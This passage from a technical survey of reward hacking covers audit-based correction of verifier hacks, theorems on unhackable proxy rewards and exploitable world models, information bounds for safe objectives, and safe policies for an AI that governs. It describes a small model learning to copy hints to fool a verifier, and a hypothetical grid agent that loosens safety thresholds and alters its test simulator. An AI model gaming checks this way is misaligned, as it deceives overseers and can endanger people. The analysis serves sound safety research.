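Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses, which reveals whether each one is correct. The correction has three steps:

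1. Use the audits to estimate which change in the model's parameters would most increase the probability of hacks.
2. Remove the part of that change that would affect the verifier's overall acceptance rate.
3. Subtract what remains from the ordinary training update.

For small steps, the correction leaves the acceptance rate unchanged, so any probability it removes from hacks goes to correct responses. Moya and colleagues call the method projected audit correction (PAC). It is unrelated to probably approximately correct learning and comes with no guarantee on sample size or failure probability.

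Their theorem assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every hack the policy can produce. If the correction is strong enough throughout training, the share of hacks among accepted responses falls exponentially toward a limit, which is lower for stronger corrections. They tested partial audits on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model. The model had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last pair. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a hack. Training lasted 20 rounds of 16 responses. The table shows percentages of responses to test prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained model:

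| Training | Accepted responses audited | Correct | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | – | 30.5 | 39.1 |
| GRPO without audits | 0% | 2.2 | 97.2 |
| With projected audit correction | 100% | 97.2 | 1.7 |
| With projected audit correction | 50% | 93.9 | 5.2 |
| With projected audit correction | 25% | 95.2 | 4.4 |
| With the same correction, skipping step 2 | 100% | 98.4 | 1.2 |
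| With the same correction, skipping step 2 | 25% | 96.1 | 3.4 |

Without audits, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses by the end, although almost all of them were wrong. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses worked nearly as well as auditing all of them, and took 72 audits per run instead of 293. Step 2 sped up learning but did not improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, 85.0% of responses to a separate set of prompts were correct with Step 2, and 65.6% without it.

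This task favors partial auditing because the hack, copying the hint, is so common that a few audits reveal it. If a different hack appeared in 1% of accepted responses, auditing a quarter of 320 accepted responses would miss it about 45% of the time. If training made that hack more common, audits would become more likely to catch it, but by then the policy would already have learned it.

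## How much of a reward must be specified before optimization is safe

Penalties and audits limit the damage that an imperfect reward does during optimization. A developer might prefer a reward that no amount of optimization could turn against its purpose. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such a reward exists. They call two rewards hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

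J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's values under the two rewards. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. If the reward that a system optimizes (the proxy) is unhackable with respect to the true reward, then raising the proxy's value never lowers the true value. Ties are allowed, so the proxy may rate two policies equally when one is truly better.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if every policy cleans a fixed set of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which together are worth more.

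A proxy is always unhackable if it gives every policy the same value (a trivial proxy) or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does (an equivalent proxy).

### Why rich policy sets rule out other proxies

The proxy that omits the kitchen becomes hackable once the robot can randomize. Always cleaning only the kitchen has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, has a true value and a proxy value of 0.5. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy value and halves the true value.

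Skalse and colleagues prove that if a policy set contains an open subset, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to it, then any two non-trivial, unhackable rewards are equivalent on that set.

The reason is geometric. With one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, each policy is a point in a triangle. Its value is a weighted average of the responses' rewards, so policies of equal value lie on straight, parallel lines. If the lines of two reward functions cross inside the triangle, they form four regions around the crossing point. Policies in one of these regions are better than the policy at the crossing point under the first reward function and worse under the second. The reward functions avoid this disagreement only if their lines coincide and their values rise in the same direction, which makes them equivalent. The same argument works for sequences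 of decisions, because a policy's value is linear in how often it takes each action in each state.

A proxy can be hackable even among near-optimal policies. Suppose responses A, B and C have true values of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the proxy scores them 1, 0.4 and 0. Starting from a policy that always gives A, moving 10% of the probability to B gives a true value of 0.95 and a proxy value of 0.94. Moving 5.5% to C instead gives 0.945 under both, so the proxy scores the worse change higher. The theorem applies to the set of all policies within any fixed distance ε > 0 of the optimum. It also applies to the set of all policies within a fixed KL divergence of a reference policy that gives every response some probability, so a KL limit can reduce the loss in true value but can't make the proxy unhackable.

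The theorem does not cover every infinite set of policies. The policies that a language model can represent contain no open subset, because the model has too few parameters. Skalse and colleagues show by example that a proxy may or may not be hackable on such a set. Suppose the proxy scores A, B and C as 1, 0 and 0. If the policies are A and all mixtures of B and C, the proxy is unhackable. If mixtures of A and C are also available, the proxy scores giving A 20% of the time and C otherwise higher than always giving B, even though switching from B to that mixture loses 0.3 in true reward.

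### Finite policy sets

On a finite set of policies, other unhackable proxies usually exist. The original theorem required only that two policies behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by requiring that the policies' visit counts, which record how often they take each action in each state, do not all lie on one line. Under that condition, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to it.

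The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite and stops when the ranking of policies first changes. At that point some policies tie, but none have swapped places. For the three policies that always give A, B or C, lowering B's reward from 0.5 to 0 produces the proxy (1, 0, 0), under which B and C tie. These changes to the reward must never make all policies tie, and the added condition guarantees that this can be avoided. With only two policies it can't be avoided, since a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse their order or make them tie. Adding a coin flip between the two policies doesn't help, because its value is always halfway between theirs.

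The theorem is of little use to a developer looking for a safe proxy, because its construction starts from the true reward.

### Unhackability compared with low regret

Perfect unhackability is a demanding condition, but it does not guarantee low regret. The proxy (1, 0.4, 0) is hackable when policies can randomize, yet fully optimizing it selects A, with zero regret. Switching to a policy that scores higher under this proxy can lower the true reward by at most 0.1, the proxy's largest error. Conversely, the proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable for the three fixed policies even if B's true reward is only 0.01. Because this proxy ties A and B, an optimizer may select B and have a regret of 0.99.

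A proxy is unhackable only if it never reverses the true reward's ranking of two policies, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the optimizer is to reach them. A regret bound constrains only the policy the system ends up with. Skalse and colleagues consider their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals that lower the true value by less than some ε. They also note that a policy with a low proxy value and a high true value is often harmless. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a solution to climate change that its proxy undervalues.

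*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a weaker definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates formally. It applies to proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy, and it counts optimizing such a proxy as hacking only if the optimal policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The learned score that favored padded answers is therefore hackable, since its optimum earns 0.4 and the reference policy earns 0.743.

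### Wrong predictions instead of wrong rewards

A system with the true reward can still choose badly if it mispredicts the effects of its actions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same definition to world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. A learned model is exploitable if some policy is better than another under the model but worse in the true environment.

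On any policy set with an open subset, every learned model is exploitable unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true one. The earlier proof for rewards doesn't carry over, because a policy's value is not linear in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares the gradients of the value under the learned and true models, which are the directions in which small policy changes raise each value fastest. If the gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small step can raise one value and lower the other. If they point the same way throughout an open subset, the two models must rank all policies identically, because the value functions are smooth. This argument also gives another proof of the result for rewards.

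The guarantee for finite sets has no counterpart here, but the paper's counterexample is harmless. It has three policies: one always earns the reward, one never does, and one earns it in only one of two states. Every possible world model ranks the first policy highest and the second lowest, so there is no inequivalent model that could mislead the planner.

The paper also gives a positive result for a weaker condition, under which the two models may disagree about a pair of policies as long as they don't both see a gap larger than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the learned model gives to any set of next states. The condition holds whenever the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount rate), is at most

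½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the limit is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far requires a model 100 times as accurate. Within the limit, the model's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most ε, so a planner that fully optimizes the model has regret of at most 2ε.

### How many bits a safe objective takes

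Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to avoid disaster. Their rewards are consequentialist: they depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes the proxy r̂ in advance. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how much r̂ reveals about the true reward r*, and a fixed-length message from the designer must contain at least that many bits.

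They define catastrophe with two baselines:

- The contemporary value V₀ is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the reward. Their example is a robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there.
- The primordial value V̄ is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent maximizes the best reward function chosen without such information. This robot might rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose. The standard deviation of the true reward in this case is σ̄.

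Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which lies between V̄ + σ̄/2 and V₀. Marklund and colleagues have in mind cases where V̄ and σ̄ are close to 0 and V₀ is much higher.

An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment can produce it, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome. The theorem states that if the agent's expected true reward is at least V†, then

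I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2),

where KL compares two coins that land heads with these probabilities. It assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that r* is independent of what the agent can attain.

For example, suppose 0.1% of outcomes are safe and have reward 1, and the rest have reward 0. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups. The agent can attain only the outcomes in one group, and the designer doesn't know which. To earn 0.5 on average, the agent needs a proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in half of the groups. This takes about 4 bits per group. (When no reward is negative, V̄ can replace V̄ + σ̄/2.) Because the proxy has to account for every group the agent might face, it takes about 4 million bits in total.

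Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that manages an energy grid, with a proxy reward that counts outages and simulation tests passed. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designer could prohibit each trick after discovering it, but could not list them all in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes of data, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

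### Which assumptions make the requirement so large

The formula alone does not make the requirement prohibitive, since 4 million bits is only half a megabyte. For the requirement to reach one terabyte per group at V† = 0.5, safe outcomes would have to make up only about 2^(−16 trillion) of the total.

Of the theorem's assumptions, the independence of rewards matters most. If the true reward is a weighted sum of 8,192 known features, with 16 bits per weight, then 131,072 bits (16 kilobytes) specify it exactly, however many outcomes there are. If the designer knows that it is one of 1,000 candidates, 10 bits are enough. Independence rules out any such structure, as in Valiant's urn when every marble is its own type. The theorem therefore shows that a safe objective takes many bits to specify if nothing can be learned about one outcome's reward from another's. This is much weaker than the claim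 that human values are too complex to specify.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and extend the theorem to rewards that are constant within known groups of similar outcomes. The bound then depends on the attainability p of a group rather than of a single outcome. They argue that this barely changes the bound, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together or not at all. But if a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million, the agent can reach at least one of them with probability of about 63%, and 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. "The grid stays up and nobody is hurt" covers an enormous number of possible histories, and a capable agent could probably bring about one of them in most environments.

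The contingency plan is necessary only because the designer fixes the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. In the simple case, a designer who could answer questions once the attainable outcomes were known would need only about 10 bits to identify one safe outcome among 1,000. Marklund and colleagues suggest learning preferences during deployment as a possible remedy. The designer would still have to recognize a safe outcome, which is difficult when they see only part of what happened.

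Marklund and colleagues assume that the environment makes simple or random behavior safe. In their simple case, the share of policies that are safe is a separate parameter, which the proof of the information bound doesn't use. It could be 90% even though only 0.1% of outcomes are safe. The assumption is plausible for a robot that hasn't learned to stand. For the coding agent, they argue that random changes to the code would not be accepted, but this relies on someone reviewing the changes. Random commands sent directly to the grid's switches could cause a blackout.

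### Limiting the agent's capabilities

If a fixed proxy is dangerous only under strong optimization, a developer can optimize it less. Marklund and colleagues model this with a KL penalty that keeps the agent close to a uniform mixture of the best uninformed policies. They prove that if the policies in the mixture sometimes differ in true value, then for any K > 0 there is a proxy with I(r*; r̂) ≤ K bits and a positive optimization strength that together give an expected true reward above V₀. They call this result Goldilocks' Law.

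The proof uses the proxy r̂ = η × r* + noise, where η is small and the noise is independent of the true reward. When optimization is weak, the true value rises in proportion to η and to how much the policies in the mixture differ in value, so the gain can be tiny. Suppose two policies lead to outcomes worth 0.9 and 0.7, η is 0.1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The better policy gets the higher score only 50.6% of the time, so even always choosing the higher-scoring policy raises the average true value from 0.8 to only 0.801.

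The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the right optimization strength. It also guarantees a gain only for a suitable proxy, and a learned reward whose errors inflate the scores of bad responses may not be one.

### Probably approximately aligned policies

A developer can also aim directly for low regret. In *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024) do this for an AI system that makes decisions for a society, such as setting tax rates. They define welfare as an average of people's utilities, using a family of averages that includes the ordinary mean, and sum future welfare discounted by γ. A policy is probably approximately aligned if, from any state, its expected future welfare is within ε of the best possible with probability at least 1 − δ.

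They prove that a computable policy of this kind exists if a world model is accurate enough. For every state and action, the KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions of the next state must be below

ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²),

where ΔW is the range of possible future welfare. The policy simulates several possible results of each action, then several results of each action that could follow, and so on. It asks a random sample of people to rate the simulated states and takes the action with the highest estimated total.

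The accuracy condition is very hard to meet. With γ = 0.9 and ε equal to 10% of ΔW, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. If a tax change has a 50% chance of causing a recession, the model must estimate that chance to within about 0.025 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to that level takes 4 million observations, and the model needs this accuracy for every action in every state. At γ = 0.99, the requirement rises to 40 billion observations. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a better algorithm might work with a less accurate model.

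Computation is another obstacle. The number of simulations does not depend on the number of possible states, but it grows exponentially with how far ahead the policy looks. With γ = 0.9, the same ε, two actions and a perfect world model, the theorem's parameters imply roughly 10^700 simulated states.

The guarantee also assumes that people can evaluate an entire state of society and that their preferences don't change, which removes most of the difficulty of specifying the reward. It depends on how individual utilities are averaged into welfare. If welfare means the utility of the worst-off person, a random sample of 1,000 people from a population of a million has a 99.9% chance of missing that person. Berdoz and Wattenhofer exclude this case from their theorems.

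### Safe policies

Because the accuracy condition is so demanding, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also propose a weaker goal, which only requires a policy to avoid decisions that rule out a good future. A policy is safe in this sense if, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action it might take leads to states from which the best possible policy could still achieve an expected future welfare of at least ω.

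They show how to make any existing policy safe, even one whose workings nobody understands. Let U be the highest possible welfare in one period. The method estimates the total welfare that could follow each action and blocks the action unless the estimate is at least

γω + U + α,

where α allows for errors in the world model and the samples. One period contributes at most U, so an action that passes must leave at least ω for the future. If the original policy takes actions A, B and C with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and only C fails the test, the restricted policy takes A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5%.

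This works with any world model in principle, but a poor model makes α so large that no action passes. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ω = 5. Then total welfare is at most 10 and the threshold is 5.5 + α. Even with unlimited simulation and ratings from everyone, an action can pass only if the model's estimate for the recession is within about 2.25 percentage points. That is 90 times looser than approximate alignment requires, but still strict for economic forecasts.

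If no action passes, the system stops making decisions. The last action it took was probably safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover what happens while nobody sets taxes. The guarantee also doesn't require the system to use the opportunities it preserves. A safe policy could waste every year's budget, as long as a better policy could always recover afterwards.
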